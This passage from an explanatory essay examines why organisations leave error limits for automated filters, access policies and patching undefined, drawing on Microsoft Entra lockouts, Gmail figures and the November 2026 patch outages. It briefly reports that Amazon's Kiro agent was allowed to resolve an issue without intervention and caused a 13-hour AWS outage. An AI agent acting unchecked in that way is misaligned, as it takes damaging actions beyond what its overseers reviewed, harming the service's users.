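That split leaves neither side with enough information to set a limit alone. The vendor knows how often its product is wrong across all customers, and each customer knows how an error affects its own staff. In the Entra lockouts, Microsoft produced the false alerts, customers' policies blocked the flagged accounts, and customers' administrators had to reset the passwords. Either side could reasonably have thought the other was responsible for preventing a mass lockout.

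Responsibility is often unclear inside organisations too. In an ISACA survey, 20% of respondents did not know who would ultimately be accountable if an AI system caused harm, and only 38% named the board or an executive. Since the main standards leave the operator to set the limit, an organisation without an accountable person may have nobody whose job is to set it.

The vendor-and-customer explanation doesn't fit the AWS outage, because Amazon built the agent, ran it and owned the service it damaged. The difficulty there was probably in separating the engineer's mistakes from the tool's. If a company treats an agent as an extension of its user, every mistake the agent makes counts as the user's, so nobody has a reason to ask how many mistakes the agent itself may make. Amazon followed the same logic when it described the outage as user error.

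A contract can state how many wrongful blocks the customer can tolerate and require the vendor to report how many it caused and withdraw any rule that exceeds that number. A small customer may not be able to negotiate these terms with Microsoft, but it can count wrongful blocks itself and decide beforehand when to switch a policy to report-only mode.

### Reluctance to write down an accepted harm

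A company that sets a limit of 200 false blocks a day also admits that it expects to stop up to 200 innocent people or programs every day. A manager may not want to sign that, particularly if a customer's lawyer could later cite it in court. Promising improvement is easier. Microsoft's review of its rules aims to "reduce similar false positive detections", and Amazon wants to prevent a repeat of the Cost Explorer outage, but neither company has stated how much of this harm it would accept.

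This is the hardest of the explanations to test, because a company with a strict private limit might issue the same statements. Direct evidence would have to come from inside the company, such as emails in which managers decide to leave a number out of a policy. None of the published accounts of the three incidents contains such evidence.

There is also some evidence against it. Google published Gmail's error rates, and its reliability engineers openly budget for failures. Microsoft advertises 99% precision for containment actions, which allows for some mistakes. Perhaps companies are more willing to publish a number that suggests quality than one that counts the people they expect to harm. A manager who is reluctant to sign the limit could write it as a service promise, such as "at least 99.998% of legitimate connections go through", which is the same limit of 2 in 100,000.

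### Errors that nobody sees

When a filter quarantines a legitimate email, the error is especially easy to miss. The recipient doesn't know the email was sent, and the sender may assume the recipient is slow to reply. If few people complain, a manager has little reason to think the organisation needs a limit on these errors.

The Entra lockouts were much more visible to the people affected, but administrators struggled to get information about them. The administrator who wrote for Office 365 for IT Pros found nothing about the problem on Microsoft's service health dashboard. TechRadar reports that Microsoft blamed one customer's lockouts on an outage in the customer's region, although nobody had reported or logged one. Administrators compared experiences on Reddit and worked out that the problem was widespread.

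Even a count designed for the purpose can miss the error. The same administrator asked Microsoft's reporting service how many sign-ins his access policies had blocked in the previous 29 days. It returned none, although his sign-in log recorded the block on his own account. He took this to mean that no attacker had tried his password. The service may file risk-based blocks under another heading. A company using this count to check its error limit would have concluded that it had locked nobody out.

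Amazon cites the lack of customer inquiries as evidence that the Cost Explorer outage mattered little. That may be right, since a customer can usually wait half a day to look at a bill. But people also don't report an outage they expect to end soon, so the lack of inquiries is weak evidence about how many customers tried to use the service.

Many errors go unnoticed until an incident groups them into a single event with a name, a start time and people who are angry about it. Only then does anyone ask how many errors would have been acceptable. Of the possible explanations, this one best explains why limits are often undefined until after an incident.

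### Pressure for speed

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports that Amazon managers set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and tracked adoption closely. Setting a target for use without one for errors encourages people to skip checks. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Still, no published evidence connects the usage goal to the decision not to intervene.

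The clearest recent example of companies putting speed ahead of testing is a series of outages from ordinary software updates, which hit US banks, airlines and government systems in November 2026. AI models had been finding security flaws much faster than people could, and companies hurried to install the fixes, or *patches*, before attackers used the same flaws. The outages didn't result from decisions by AI systems, but the people installing the patches had to choose between acting quickly and testing first, as someone releasing a filter does.

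Security teams had far more flaws to patch than a year earlier. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the November update fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to install patches alongside 3,000 of its own staff. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws.

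#### Which outages the patches explain

The evidence is strongest for the banks. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, publicly blamed the outages on security patching done in real time. Bank executives had reportedly told members of Congress the same thing in private.

For the other outages the link is weaker or absent:

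- A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency itself mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which might or might not have included such patches.
- The Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide after excessive data flooded its network. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) reports that a contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two suspected sources.
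- Microsoft 365, which includes Exchange Online and Teams, failed on 12 November because of a defect in an update from July.

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told a congressional hearing that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related.

Haste, by contrast, does not seem to have caused the Microsoft 365 outage. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the July update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months. The tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, but the defect was worse on newer machines with more, so running the same tests for longer would not have helped. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), reduced capacity during maintenance then coincided with peak North American use and the move of Teams traffic to the servers that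 handle Exchange Online. Each server that stopped responding passed its traffic to the next, and within two hours more than 80% of them were unresponsive.

#### Whether haste excuses a missing limit

People disagree about whether the patching outages were avoidable. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, calls them a failure of implementation, because the person who approves a patch sees the recommendation but not the systems it will affect. Steinhauer considers them a necessary phase that should pass once companies fix the underlying flaws. He compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting the bridge collapse.

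Steinhauer's argument justifies accepting some outages, which gives companies a reason to decide how many. It also applies only to urgent patches. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. Some of the rest will turn out to be dangerous, so a company can't ignore them, but the patches for most of them can probably wait for normal testing.

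Writing a limit takes an afternoon, so the need for speed doesn't explain why people have none, though it does explain why they skip a four-week trial. In an emergency, a limit saves time. Suppose a bank with 5,000 servers has agreed that an urgent patch goes to 50 of them first, and that installation stops if more than one fails to restart. The engineer on duty can begin at once without asking how much disruption the bank will accept. If nobody has agreed a number, the engineer has to guess or find a manager in the middle of the night.

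### Whether a limit without live data is arbitrary

Some engineers would defend waiting, because a limit written before a system has handled live traffic is partly a guess. A limit that is too strict may lead the company to switch off a useful filter or staff to ignore the limit, while one that is too loose gives managers a false sense of safety. Test results are a poor guide, since detectors often produce far more false positives in live use than their developers expected. These engineers would argue for releasing the system carefully, watching it for a few months and then choosing a realistic number.

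The weakness in this argument is that a limit depends on how much harm the organisation can bear, and live data only measure how much harm the system does. Before the example company chose a filter, its help desk could handle only 200 false blocks a day. If the company waits to set a limit and the filter makes 600 false blocks a day, 600 will look like a realistic limit. Shadow mode also provides much of the live data without the harm, so an organisation rarely has to choose between a pure guess and a public trial.

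Even a roughly guessed limit can help a firm catch a large failure. Suppose a firm receives 20,000 legitimate emails a day and borrows Gmail's figure of 0.05% as its limit, which allows 10 wrongly quarantined messages a day. A faulty new rule then quarantines 1% of legitimate mail, or 200 messages a day. If mail arrives evenly, the rule uses up the day's allowance in 72 minutes. If the firm could have tolerated 30 a day, its limit was three times too strict, but the rule would still have reached the looser limit in 3.6 hours. Without any limit, a fault that lasted as long as the Exchange Online incident would quarantine about 1,500 messages. A limit helps this much only if someone checks the quarantine every hour or so.

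The objection is stronger when the change is small. If the new rule raised errors from 10 messages a day to 20, the firm would need to know whether its tolerance was 10 or 30, and it couldn't learn that from a borrowed figure. A few weeks of data on complaints, late replies and staff time would help.

A provisional limit therefore needs a review date and a rule about what justifies changing it. If the example company's help desk finds that most false blocks take two minutes to reverse, the desk may be able to handle 300 a day, and the company can raise the limit. It should not raise the limit just because the filter keeps exceeding it. To guard against this, someone outside the team that runs the filter should approve each change and record the reason.
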